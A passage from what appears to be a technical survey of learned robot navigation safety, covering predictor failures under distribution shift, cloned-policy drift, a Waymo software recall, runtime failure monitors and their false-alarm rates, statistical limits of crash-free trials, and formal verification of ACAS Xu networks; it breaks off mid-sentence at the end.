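Many planners rely on a separate network to predict where others will go, and that network can also fail when conditions change. The best evidence comes from road vehicles. *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) split about 45,000 recorded traffic scenes in four ways, each time training and validating the predictors on 85% of the scenes and testing them on the rest. One split was random, and the other three each reserved a particular kind of scene for the test.

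These are the average changes across five predictors, relative to scenes like those in training. The position error is the distance between the road user's true final position and the closest of six predictions. A predicted collision is a predicted path that comes within 25 centimetres of the path another road user actually took:

| Scenes in the test | Final position error | Predicted collisions |
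|---|---|---|
| Random selection | +0.6% | −0.2% |
| Many irrelevant road users, removed from the input | +21.1% | −21.9% |
| High relevance to safety | +10.9% | +25.6% |
| Unfamiliar road layouts | +13.0% | −5.4% |

The random division barely affected the error, so an ordinary test set would not have revealed the other results. In the second row, removing road users that human annotators had judged irrelevant should not have changed a good prediction. But the test scenes were also the busiest, so the removal may not explain the whole increase in error.

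Of the three shifts, the one to the scenes most relevant to safety raised position errors the least but predicted collisions the most. A team that monitored only the average position error would have missed the increase in collisions. This is a particular concern for planners that use prediction regions, because regions calibrated on ordinary scenes may be too small in dangerous ones.

The size of the drop in accuracy is also a poor way to choose a predictor. In the safety-relevant scenes, the final error of Wayformer, one of the more accurate networks, rose by 11%, from 2.1 to 2.4 metres. The error of a simple predictor that used no map or information about other road users rose by only 3%, but it was already 11 metres.

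### How cloned policies drift towards obstacles

A robot that learns from demonstrations can face unfamiliar situations even if the building, the sensors and the people stay the same, because it can end up in places the demonstrator never went. Wibowo and colleagues would not call this a distribution shift, since no part of the world has changed.

Suppose a policy is trained to imitate recordings of a skilled driver who always keeps the robot at least 40 centimetres from the walls. If the robot's heading is off by 2 degrees and the policy doesn't correct it, the robot drifts about 17 centimetres sideways over 5 metres, which can take it closer to a wall than it ever came in the recordings.

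Suppose a policy has a 0.1% chance of giving a wrong command at each step. Over 300 steps, or 30 seconds at ten steps a second, it would give 0.3 wrong commands on average if the errors were independent. If instead the first error put the robot in an unfamiliar situation where every later command was wrong, the average would be about 41. Real policies often recover, so they fall somewhere between these extremes.

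*Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested cloning on a simulated wheeled robot. The cloned policy trained only on another learned policy's successful runs in one cluttered room. It collided in 5.3% of runs in that room, 3.3% in a second room and 30.7% in a third, where it often hit obstacles in narrow passages. In the second room, it also ran out of time in 12% of runs.

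These results fit the explanation that demonstrations lack recoveries near obstacles, but they don't prove it. The third room had a different layout, so some collisions may have come from unfamiliar scenes rather than drift. A direct test would start the robot at various distances from a wall and measure how often it recovers.

The Go1 experiments give clearer evidence of a missing skill. The robot could walk sideways, but the demonstrator's planning software only turned and drove forwards, so the sideways speed was exactly zero across about 8.65 million recorded frames. One attempted fix trained the network to respond more consistently, but this halved the effect of the LiDAR readings on its turning and so suppressed the only evasive movement the demonstrator had shown.

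### The 2025 Waymo recall

Researchers can easily tell which component changed in a simulation because they changed it themselves, but records from robots in use are much less clear. On 12 May 2025, the self-driving car company Waymo filed a recall of the software in 1,212 vehicles with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, because some of its vehicles had collided with chains, gates and similar barriers. The filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), lists seven collisions between December 2022 and April 2024 and nine more between February and December 2024, none of which injured anyone.

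Waymo attributes the collisions to the way its system detected the barriers or the way it responded to them. It entered "NR" (not reported) in the filing's field for the cause. The filing therefore doesn't establish that a learned planner was at fault, or even that the vehicles had detected the barriers. Waymo also doesn't say in the filing whether such barriers were rare in the training data.

A chain across a driveway is thin and may look like open space, and a gate can be either a passage or an obstacle. The 16 collisions could have come from a situation missing from the vehicles' training, a sensor limitation, a tracking error or a badly chosen rule. The case shows that collisions with one class of stationary obstacle can recur for two years in a professionally monitored fleet. It doesn't give a collision rate, which would require the distance driven or the number of barriers passed.

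Waymo had already identified these barriers as an area for improvement when NHTSA opened its investigation in May 2024. The company began releasing the corrected software on 7 November 2024, and all affected vehicles had it by 26 December (NHTSA, 2025). The last listed collision happened on 11 December, during the rollout, and it is unclear from the filing whether that vehicle had the update. Waymo says the new software made such collisions significantly less likely.

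Waymo has since recalled software for other unusual road conditions. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), its vehicles might detect a flooded lane on a faster road and slow but not stop, so this failure, as described, came after detection. Another recall, in NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), covered 3,871 vehicles.

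### Randomised training

The usual precaution is *domain randomisation*, in which the simulator varies features such as colours, friction and obstacle positions between episodes so that the policy can't rely on a single value of any of them. This can work very well when the designer knows what will vary. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* reports that earlier researchers achieved perfect generalisation in similar gridworlds by training on 10,000 of them. Their test worlds were of the same kind as their training worlds, a condition that Leike and colleagues had avoided.

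Randomising the training scenes can make a policy worse if it leaves out the changes the policy will later face. When Zhalehmehrabi and colleagues trained the driving policy in several differently coloured scenes, its average success in new scenes fell from 63.6% to 54.3%. All the training floors had uniform colours, while some of the test floors had textures. The researchers conclude that the policy had overfitted to constant colours.

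Friction raises a similar problem. If a policy is trained only on braking decelerations between 1 and 3 metres per second squared, its training does not cover a slippery floor where the robot can brake at only 0.5. Widening the range to include 0.5 may make the robot move slowly on every floor, unless it can estimate the grip from its recent movement. Even the wider range is a guess about the conditions the robot will meet, and training does not reveal which ones the designer left out.

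### More data

Collecting more data helps if the new data contain the missing situation or skill. The Go1's original demonstrator never sidestepped, so another million frames from it would have added no examples of sidestepping. Zhang and colleagues gave the demonstrator a layer that could sidestep and brake, then recorded new demonstrations. The student's average success rate, weighted towards the densest rooms, rose from 78.7% to 91.0%.

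Even the right demonstrations may not be enough if the robot can't copy them. Another version of the planner predicted a series of points, and a separate controller steered towards them. This version's score fell to 8.1% after training on similar evasive demonstrations, although this was a single training run. The controller could only turn and drive forwards, so the robot couldn't carry out the sidesteps in the data.

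Wang and colleagues added crash data to their wheeled robot's training, with one crash frame for every nine from successful runs. A critic learned from both which actions tend to end badly, while the policy copied only actions from successful runs and gave more weight to those the critic rated highly. The average collision rate over the three rooms was 10.9%, compared with 13.1% for plain cloning. But the same method without crash data had a rate of 12.3%, so adding the crashes lowered it by only 1.4 points, which is within the variation between runs. Mixing crashes into the training data without separating them from successful runs in this way raised the rate to 14.8%.

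In the hardest room, the best version still collided in 25.3% of runs. One likely reason is that crash data can show that a position beside a wall is dangerous without showing a way out, so the policy has no recovery to copy unless a successful run escaped from there.

### Adapting during operation

A robot can also adjust while it drives. The method of Yao and colleagues enlarges its zones when predictions go wrong, and it needs no list of possible changes in advance. It reacts only after some errors, so it gives little protection against the first person who suddenly runs. The policy itself stays fixed, so changing the zones cannot adapt it to a wet floor.

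Retraining the policy during operation could cover more kinds of change, but the robot would have to drive with the old policy until the new one was ready. Wibowo and colleagues include recovery time in their measure of adaptation for this reason. A real robot that recovers slowly can have several more collisions.

A separate filter can make an existing policy more cautious without retraining. Zhang and colleagues used one that slows the robot when its commanded direction leads towards a nearby obstacle. Adding it to another version of their Go1 planner raised the weighted success rate from 87.5% to 92.4%. They chose the best of five settings using the same obstacle densities they used for the final score, so the improvement may be smaller on new densities.

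All of these adjustments depend on a signal that something is wrong, such as a prediction error or an obstacle in the LiDAR scan, and that signal may come too late. A running pedestrian causes a prediction error within a fraction of a second, but a chain that the sensors miss causes none until the robot hits it.

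## Whether a robot can tell that its planner is about to fail

A *runtime monitor* is software that checks a planner while the robot drives. It computes a score at each control cycle. If the score passes a threshold, the robot slows down, stops, switches to a backup planner or calls a person.

Some monitors estimate danger, such as the network in *DUGM-R* (Feng, Rubio-Solis and colleagues, 2026), which was trained to predict whether a wheeled robot's planner would make it hit something in the next four seconds. Others measure how unfamiliar the scene is, such as *InFeR* (Wang, Loo and Hsu, 2025), which scores how far a four-legged robot's camera images depart from its training images. After an alarm from *InFeR*, the robot turns away from the unfamiliar part of the image or retraces its steps, and if several attempts fail, it halts and asks for help. The two kinds of score can disagree, because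 a robot can meet something unfamiliar but harmless, such as a new poster on a wall, or something dangerous in a familiar place, such as a trolley speeding down a corridor.

### Disagreement as a measure of ignorance

A single network's output doesn't show how little training data supports it. One remedy is an *ensemble*, several networks that learn the same task from different random starting points and different samples of the data. Training pushes them towards the same answer in familiar scenes, but their answers tend to spread out in unfamiliar ones. If five networks output 2%, 3%, 2%, 4% and 3%, the average is probably reasonable. If they output 5%, 80%, 30%, 60% and 10%, the robot can treat the wide spread as a warning that the average of 37% means little.

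*Monte Carlo dropout* gets a similar spread of outputs from one network. The software runs the same input through the network many times, with a different random set of units switched off each time, and measures how much the outputs vary.

In 2018, Lütjens, Everett and How, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, combined both methods for a simulated robot avoiding one moving obstacle. The networks predicted a collision probability for each of a set of straight-line moves, and the robot took the move with the lowest

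λᵥ × variance + λ_c × average collision probability + λ_g × time to goal

where the three λs are weights. Of two moves with the same average risk, the robot therefore preferred the one on which the networks agreed.

The team then corrupted the robot's inputs in ways it had not encountered in training. The total variance rose from 0.36 in training conditions to 0.82 with added noise, 1.93 with a fifth of the observations missing, and 2.41 with the obstacle's position hidden. In most of these tests, the robot collided less often than one that ignored the variance.

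But the variance did not rise significantly when the obstacle stopped cooperating, even though every obstacle in training had helped to avoid the robot. Such a change matters a great deal near people. Lütjens and colleagues suggest that the networks may not have treated the behaviour as new, since cooperative obstacles also move in straight lines when they are far away, or that dropout underestimated the uncertainty.

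### Recent tests of disagreement

Newer results are mixed, and the most direct test of collision prediction, which concerns road vehicles, is discouraging. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared monitors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous moment scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A plan counted as dangerous if it came within a metre of another road user.

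Dropout scored 0.64 on recorded driving and 0.50 in a simulator of dangerous scenes. The spread of an ensemble's planned endpoints scored 0.60 for one planner and 0.63 for another. A monitor trained to predict collisions from the planner's internal signals and its predictions of other road users' paths scored at least 0.90 on recorded driving for all four planners tested.

Spread shows whether the networks would drive to different places, not whether they would hit something. Five planners may choose different sides when passing a parked van, even though both sides are safe. They may also all choose a path through a pedestrian none of them detected. Xiong's ensembles were particularly exposed to this second problem because their members shared the same detection modules, so a fully independent ensemble might do better.

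However, separately trained networks can make the same error. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) trained ten networks to predict how a car's bumper beam deforms. They were more accurate than a dropout network, but their uncertainty band contained the true value at only 42% of time steps because all ten had much the same bias.

How well a detector works also depends on what has changed and on the task. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors, including ensemble disagreement, on a simulated lunar lander. Several detected corrupted observations well, but delayed observations and changed responses to commands remained difficult to detect. A slippery floor is one of the difficult cases for a mobile robot, because it changes how the robot responds to commands. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection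 in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) tested disagreement among slightly altered copies of one network on robot arms. When objects were moved to new positions, AUROC was 0.96 in one group of tasks and 0.64 in another.

Disagreement can also be slow to compute. In *Coherent Moment Propagation*, Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2026) timed methods for estimating uncertainty from a single trained model. On large robot-arm models, every method they timed took at least half a second per decision, long enough for a robot moving at 2 metres per second to travel a metre. Small navigation networks are much faster, and Lütjens and colleagues needed 32 milliseconds for a hundred passes.

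Some published scores overstate how well a monitor predicts failure. Failed runs often last until the time limit, so a signal that only grows with time can appear to predict failure. *EgoOddball* (2026) cites one test in which a counter reached a perfect AUROC of 1.00, and another in which a monitor's score fell from 0.98 to 0.64 after a control for early exposure.

### Collisions inside successful runs

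To judge a monitor, researchers need to know when collisions happened, but a success rate can hide them. *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) shows how serious this problem is using VLN-SAFE, a benchmark for robots that follow instructions in everyday language, such as "go downstairs, turn left, and stop by the kitchen table".

Pham and colleagues ran six published agents, without retraining them, on 1,839 routes through simulated indoor scenes. A run succeeds if the agent stops within 3 metres of the goal. A collision occurs when the simulator cuts short a forward movement that would have taken the agent off the free floor. In the usual setting, the agent then slides along the obstacle. They also tested a blocking setting, in which the agent stays where it is.

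| Agent | Success, sliding | Success, blocking | Successful runs with contact, sliding |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniNav | 67.5% | 31.4% | 56.8% |
| ETP-R1 | 64.6% | 50.5% | 41.7% |
| ETPNav | 56.9% | 41.5% | 40.2% |
| StreamVLN | 56.0% | 27.7% | 38.5% |
| CMA | 30.2% | 12.1% | 40.9% |
| Seq2Seq | 22.1% | 10.4% | 41.5% |

When agents could slide along obstacles, 38.5% to 56.8% of their successful runs included contact. Preventing sliding lowered success rates by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points. OmniNav had the highest success rate with sliding, but also the most contact and the largest drop without it, so a team choosing by the usual success rate would have picked the agent that depended most on sliding.

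In successful runs with contact, the median first collision came between 32% and 46% of the way through, depending on the agent.

Some software infers a collision when the robot fails to move. When the agent could slide along obstacles, this method missed contact in 78% to 88% of the runs where it occurred, because the agent kept moving. For ETP-R1, the method would have detected contact in 6.4% of successful runs, when 41.7% actually had it.

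These figures measure how often contact occurs, not how much harm it causes. The simulator doesn't calculate impact forces, and the scenes contain no moving people.

### Which signals predict a collision

In the blocking setting, Pham and colleagues then tested how well three sources of warning could predict a collision within the next three actions.

The policy's own scores show how evenly it rates its options, how far the best option is ahead of the second, and how strongly it favours stopping. Depth geometry gives the clearance the agent would have after its next forward step, calculated from depth cameras. Movement history records whether the agent has already tried to move forward from the same position and heading and got stuck. These are the AUROC ranges across agents:

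| Signal | All decisions | Places where the agent had not yet got stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's own scores | 0.30–0.67 | 0.48–0.65 |
| Depth geometry | 0.76–0.83 | 0.71–0.85 |
| Movement history | 0.86–0.98 | no warning possible |

The policy's scores are weak and inconsistent predictors of danger. An AUROC of 0.30 means that higher scores went with *less* danger. Because this reversal doesn't hold for every agent, a monitor based on these scores would need separate tuning for each policy.

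Movement history looks like the best predictor of failure because blocked agents repeatedly push against the same obstacle, which makes failures after the first easy to predict. On a real robot, the first impact may break something, and only depth gives a useful warning before it.

Switching to the policy's second choice would rarely have helped either. Only 0.4% to 4.0% of risky decisions had a safe alternative that the policy rated almost as highly.

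### The VLN-SAFE guard

Pham and colleagues built a guard from depth and movement history. It needs no training and works as follows:

1. The policy proposes an action. Turns and stops go through unchanged.
2. The guard rejects a forward step if it would leave less than 5 centimetres of clearance, or if the same step has already failed from the same position and heading.
3. After a rejection, the guard looks for the smallest turn, up to 90 degrees either way, that opens a clear path two steps long. If the policy was already about to stop, the guard lets it stop.
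4. The agent turns and takes one step, which has to pass the same checks. The policy then takes over again.

Too many rejections could trap the agent, so after three depth rejections in a row, the guard allows steps with too little clearance until the policy proposes a clear one. After twelve depth rejections in one run, it stops enforcing the depth check altogether.

The guard produced these results in the blocking setting. A collision step is one blocked forward action, and an unbroken series of them counts as one separate contact:

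| Agent | Success | Collision steps per run | Separate contacts per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETP-R1 | 50.5% → 57.4% | 18.1 → 3.2 | 2.60 → 2.65 |
| ETPNav | 41.5% → 52.2% | 21.1 → 3.0 | 2.15 → 2.51 |
| OmniNav | 31.4% → 60.7% | 18.7 → 7.1 | 3.36 → 6.27 |
| StreamVLN | 27.7% → 50.1% | 201.5 → 6.8 | 46.78 → 6.29 |
| CMA | 12.1% → 24.7% | 299.8 → 6.3 | 3.63 → 5.78 |

Collision steps fell by 62% to 98%, and success rose by 6.9 to 29.3 points, mostly because the guard freed agents that would otherwise have stayed stuck. But the number of separate contacts rose for three of the five agents, because the guard breaks one long push into several short ones, often close together. This is an improvement only if the damage comes from sustained pushing rather than from each new impact.

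With sliding, where agents rarely get stuck, the guard left success rates almost unchanged, but the share of runs that succeeded without any contact rose by 4.1 to 12.4 percentage points.

Tests on ETP-R1 measured what each of the guard's signals contributes. With movement history alone, the success rate was 57.6%, as high as with the full guard, but contact-free successes stayed at 29.1% of runs, the same as without a guard. With depth alone, contact-free successes rose to 39.2%, the same as with the full guard. They reached 61.3% when the guard had perfect knowledge of the free floor and the same escape moves, so better obstacle detection would help a lot.

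Pham and colleagues call the guard a heuristic, not a guarantee, because depth cameras miss some boundaries and the limits on rejections let risky steps through by design. Between 49% and 62% of the remaining collision steps happened during the guard's own escape moves. Errors in the robot's estimate of its position could also make the guard miss a repeated attempt. They have not tested the guard on a physical robot.

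### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of dangerous moments and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, and one moment in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 100,000 moments, 100 are dangerous, and the monitor catches 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 safe moments, which is 4,995 false alarms. The share of alarms that are right is

90 / (90 + 4,995) = 1.8%

At ten checks a second, there is a false alarm every two seconds on average, although in practice many would come in bursts.

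Most of the monitor's alarms are false because danger is rare. If one moment in 20 were dangerous, as might happen in a dense crowd, 49% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. For half its alarms to be correct when only one moment in 1,000 is dangerous, it would have to flag no more than 0.09% of safe moments.

Xiong's results show the same effect. The threshold was set to catch half of the dangerous plans. In the simulator, where half of all plans were dangerous, 95% of the best monitor's alarms were correct. On recorded driving, where 8% of plans were dangerous, only 63% of its alarms were correct. Its AUROC was similar in both tests (0.87 and 0.90), so AUROC alone would not have shown the difference.

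Xiong and colleagues also counted whole episodes instead of single moments, which is closer to what an operator would experience. Their best monitor caught 34% to 54% of the dangerous episodes, depending on the planner, with one false alarm every two minutes, and 71% to 84% with one every 30 seconds. They note that 50 minutes of test driving can't establish a rate such as one false alarm an hour.

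False alarms are also likely to cluster in certain situations. In *Fisher-Preserving Guidance* (2026), the uncertainty of a camera-based navigation policy rose when images were abnormal, but also at ordinary intersections, where a small difference in the image can change the correct command. A monitor that slows the robot whenever uncertainty passes a low threshold might slow it at every intersection.

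### Choosing a threshold

The right threshold depends on what the robot does after an alarm. In the example, there are about 55 false alarms for every real one. If the robot slows down and loses one second at each alarm, the false ones waste about a minute for each danger caught, which is probably acceptable. If it instead calls an operator who spends three minutes on each alarm, the false ones waste nearly three hours, and the operator will probably start ignoring the alarms. So it makes sense to slow the robot at a low score and call an operator only at a high one.

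A false alarm from the VLN-SAFE guard usually causes only a short detour. Doubling the guard's clearance threshold to 10 centimetres raised ETP-R1's success rate from 57.4% to 59.1% and its contact-free successes from 39.2% to 47.0%.

Feng and colleagues considered only thresholds at which the monitor caught at least 90% of dangerous moments, flagged at most 25% of safe ones and gave at least half a second of warning on average. Among these, they preferred thresholds with fewer false alarms. With the chosen threshold, the monitor caught 90.0% of dangerous moments and flagged 1.14% of safe ones. If one moment in 1,000 were dangerous, about 7% of its alarms would be right.

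After an alarm, a separately trained recovery policy drives the robot until the score falls to half the threshold, which prevents rapid switching between it and the planner. In 90 simulated hospital runs, collisions fell from 25.6% to 13.3% of runs, and time-outs rose from 5.6% to 10.0%. On a real robot, collisions fell from five runs in 24 to one, and three runs timed out. Feng and colleagues describe the score as uncalibrated, so a score of 0.6 doesn't mean a 60% chance of a collision. They chose the threshold in a simpler simulator, so its error rates may differ in the hospital scenes.

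Conformal prediction can set the size of a region around a pedestrian forecast, and it can also set the threshold at which a monitor raises an alarm. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) sets this threshold from only a few successful runs. But successful runs can only limit how often the monitor interrupts a run that would have gone well, and can't show how many failures it would miss. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out that a guarantee on detection would require data from both successful and failed runs.

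### When stopping is not safe

An alarm is useful only if the robot still has time to act on it. Half a second's warning is plenty for Feng's robot, whose top speed is 0.22 metres per second. But the robot from the stopping-distance example needs 2.4 metres to stop from 2 metres per second. Half a second before impact, it is only 1 metre from the obstacle, so it would still hit it at about 1.7 metres per second.

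A robot that stops in time may still be hit if the obstacle keeps moving toward it. Xiong and colleagues connected their best monitor to the brakes of a simulated car. The collision rate fell from 36.6% to 0.6% with stationary obstacles and from 70.0% to 14.8% with vehicles approaching from the side, but only from 85.2% to 55.6% with oncoming vehicles. All of these scenes were designed to be dangerous, so the test could not measure the harm unnecessary braking would do in ordinary traffic.

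Switching to a backup planner can itself cause a collision. Lütjens and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian directly ahead, whom the learned planner would pass on the left and the backup on the right. Gradually blending the two commands could steer the robot straight into the pedestrian. Slowing down or stopping isn't always safe either, so Lütjens and colleagues prefer the robot to keep further away from uncertain areas from the start.

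False alarms are dangerous for a robot that can't stop safely. Suppose an emergency stop in front of following traffic causes a collision 2% of the time. With 55 false alarms for every real one, the unnecessary stops cause about 1.1 collisions for each danger the monitor catches. Even if every justified stop prevented a collision, the robot would be safer without that monitor.

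## What testing and formal verification can establish

Before a robot goes into service, someone has to decide whether its collision rate is low enough. The main ways to get evidence are to run the robot many times and count collisions, or to try to prove a statement about its network that holds for every input in some set.

### What clean trials prove

Suppose a robot has the same probability p of a collision on every run, and the runs are independent. The chance of n runs without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest collision rate that n clean runs leave open at 95% confidence is the p for which this chance is 5%:

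p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten runs it is 26%. A robot that collides on a quarter of its runs will still, about one time in twenty, get through ten of them cleanly. For larger n the formula is close to 3/n:

| Clean runs | Collision rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Showing that the collision rate is below 1 in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 runs without a collision. At five minutes each, that is 104 days of nonstop driving. If one collision occurs, the requirement rises to about 47,000 runs.

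To have a good chance of passing, the robot also needs a true failure rate well below the claimed one. A robot with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure, while one with a rate of 1 in 100,000 has a 74% chance.

The method for calculating a 95% upper limit on the collision rate sets the limit too low at most one time in twenty. This guarantee doesn't hold if a team tests many versions and reports only the best result. If 14 versions each collide on 26% of runs, there is a slightly better than even chance that at least one completes ten runs without a collision. To get a valid limit, the team would have to test the best version again, using only the new runs.

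### Reading the humanoid trials

With its safety filter on, the walking robot of Compton and colleagues had no collisions in ten runs through each of three sets of obstacles. For each set, that result is consistent with a true collision rate of up to 26%. With the filter off, the robot had four collisions in ten runs among hanging tubes, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

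Whether the filter helped is a different question, and easier to answer, because the runs came in pairs. The robot covered each start and goal once with the filter off and once with it on. Only pairs with different outcomes count. Among the hanging tubes there were four, and in all four the collision happened with the filter off. If the filter made no difference, each pair would be like a coin toss, and the chance of all four falling the same way, in either direction, is

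2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125

That is too high to rule out luck at the usual 0.05 threshold. Adding the two collisions among the ladders gives six pairs and 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.031, which is below the threshold. But the six pairs are not fully independent, because the same ten starts and goals recur in both settings, and pooling the settings after seeing the results would make 0.031 too favourable. A better reason to believe in the filter is that it treats any LiDAR point above the floor as an obstacle. The trials are consistent with that explanation but are too few to show on their own that the filter works.

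*Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* uses a larger paired test. Every combination of policy and filter gets 100 trials in each scene, with identical starts, goals and human movements. Pairing makes the comparison between filters more precise, but it doesn't reduce the upper limit on the collision rate, which is still 3% after 100 trials without a collision.

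### When old runs stop counting

The formula assumes independent runs. Suppose the 30,000 runs consist of 100 in each of 300 layouts, and the layout alone determines whether the robot collides. Then the team has 300 independent observations, which support the claim that fewer than 1% of layouts cause collisions. This bound is a hundred times weaker than the 1 in 10,000 that independent runs would support. Real cases usually fall between these extremes, and a run in a new layout adds more evidence than another run in a layout already tested.

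A software update creates a new planner, so failure-free runs collected before the update are evidence about the old one. A fleet that makes 1,000 runs a day needs a month to collect 30,000. If the software is updated monthly, each version is replaced just as enough runs have been collected to evaluate it.

Engineers can sometimes reuse the old runs as tests of the new version by feeding it the recorded sensor data. If it outputs the same command at every step, the runs would have gone the same way, and they still count as tests provided nobody used the recordings to train or choose the new version. Once a command differs, the robot would have moved differently, so the rest of that recording no longer applies.

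A change of operating domain can invalidate the result even if the software stays the same. Suppose the 30,000 clean runs took place in a warehouse without forklifts, and the robot moves to a site where it encounters a forklift in one run in 100. The old runs contain no information about those encounters, so the upper limit on the overall failure rate rises from 0.01% to about 1%.

### Searching for rare failures

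Simulation can reduce the number of runs needed to estimate a collision rate by making rare situations common. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a shelf in 1 run in 1,000. An engineer simulates 10,000 runs in which this always happens, and the robot collides in 200 of them, or 2%. The collision rate from this hazard is therefore 2% of 1/1,000, or 1 in 50,000 runs. Ordinary random simulation would need about ten million runs to produce 200 such collisions.

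The estimated collision rate is accurate only if pedestrians step out in one run in 1,000. If they step out in one run in 100, the true rate is ten times higher, and no amount of simulation will reveal the error. The method also covers only the hazard that the engineer thought of, and it relies on simulated pedestrians behaving like real ones.

Some searches use an algorithm that adjusts the scene to try to make the robot crash. This is a good way to find bugs, but the number of crashes found doesn't indicate how often the robot would crash in use, because the algorithm chose those scenes for being dangerous. A search that finds no crashes is also hard to interpret, because the formula for bounding the crash rate after crash-free trials assumes that the scenes were drawn at random.

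### A bound for rooms nobody has tested

A policy usually performs better in its training rooms than in new ones. A *generalisation bound* limits how much worse its average performance in new rooms can be. In *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, Hsu, Ren and colleagues (2022) calculated such a bound for a robot that steers by camera and tested the result on a four-legged robot.

Hsu and colleagues trained the robot in two stages, both in simulation. It practised among randomly placed furniture in the first stage, called Sim, and in 1,000 realistic room layouts in the second, called Lab. A backup policy took over whenever a learned estimate of the robot's closest future distance to an obstacle fell too low.

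The driving policy receives a list of random numbers at the start of each run, and different numbers lead to different routes around the furniture. The first stage trains the networks. The Lab stage leaves them fixed and changes only the probabilities with which the numbers are drawn. If P₀ is the distribution before the Lab stage and P the one after it, then with confidence 1 − δ

average in new rooms ≥ average in the N Lab rooms − √((KL(P‖P₀) + log(2√N/δ)) / 2N)

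Here the average can be the share of runs without a collision. KL measures how far the Lab stage moved the distribution. A large move could mean that the policy has adapted to these particular rooms, so it lowers the bound. With δ = 0.01 and no move at all, the subtraction is 6.6 percentage points for 1,000 rooms and 19.5 points for 100. (The published figures use a somewhat tighter version.)

For the realistic rooms, these were the results:

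| | Bound, at 99% confidence | New simulated rooms | Real robot, 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collision | 70.8% | 79.4% | 86.7% |
| Reached the goal without a collision | 70.1% | 78.6% | 76.7% |

The guarantee allows collisions in up to 29.2% of runs. The guarantee for an earlier method of the same kind, without the backup policy, allowed them in up to 69.6%.

The bound is looser than an ordinary test would give. If the robot had made one run in each of 1,000 fresh rooms and avoided collisions in 79.4% of them, the guaranteed rate would be about 76% at the same 99% confidence. But the generalisation bound uses the training rooms as evidence, so none have to be set aside for testing. It still needs many rooms, at least a few hundred according to Hsu and colleagues. The resulting guarantee holds with a stated confidence, which basic conformal guarantees don't provide because they hold on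 average over calibration sets.

The proof assumes that the 1,000 Lab rooms are independent draws from one source, and that the next room is another draw from it. The source can be anything, and nobody needs to describe it mathematically, but it has to stay the same. A real kitchen does not come from a dataset of simulated rooms, and Hsu and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes no shift between Lab and reality.

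The trials on the real robot are encouraging, but they can't validate the guarantee, even though the team thinks they do. The team picked ten places that resembled the simulated rooms and ran the robot three times in each. Four of the 30 runs ended in a collision. Even if all 30 had been independent, that result would be consistent with a true collision rate anywhere from 4% to 31%.

### Proving a statement about every input

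Formal verification of a network replaces sampling with a proof that, for every input in a set X, the output stays in a set Y. A miniature example is a network that turns the clear distance ahead, d metres, into a speed:

speed = max(0, 2d − 1) − max(0, 2d − 3)

The function max(0, x), called a *ReLU*, is a standard building block of neural networks. Suppose the robot must stand still whenever d is between 0 and 0.5. In that range, 2d − 1 and 2d − 3 are never positive, so both ReLUs output 0 and the speed is 0. This proves the requirement for infinitely many distances at once, which no finite number of tests could do.

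Real networks are hard to verify because many ReLUs can be either on (passing their input through) or off (outputting 0), depending on which input from the set the network receives. For any fixed pattern of on and off, the network is a linear function, and standard methods solve the problem quickly. But 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ patterns, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that the problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every network.

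Their program avoids checking most of the on/off patterns. It begins with the linear constraints and lets ReLUs temporarily have impossible values, then repairs them one at a time. It considers "on" and "off" as separate cases only for a ReLU it has already repaired several times. Splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs this way was often enough to settle all the others.

### ACAS Xu: sound advice that still leads to collisions

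The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises a weak or strong turn to either side, or reports "clear of conflict". An early design needed a 2-gigabyte lookup table. Researchers compressed it into 45 neural networks of 300 ReLUs each that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and both aircraft's speeds.

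Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, including these:

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each | Proved for all |
| Intruder far away and much slower: the penalty score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
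| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | False |

The last result included a specific input that breaks the rule, which the developers could use for retraining. The proofs were slow, and the one about distant intruders took about 110 hours of computing. Katz and colleagues also acknowledge that their program used rounded arithmetic, so it doesn't strictly guarantee that its answers are correct.

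Each of these properties concerns a single decision. Advising a turn when an intruder is straight ahead is sensible, but the turn may come too late, or the next advice may reverse it. Ruling out collisions requires *closed-loop verification*, a proof that covers the whole loop in which the network's advice moves the aircraft and the aircraft's new position becomes the network's next input.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, did this by working backwards:

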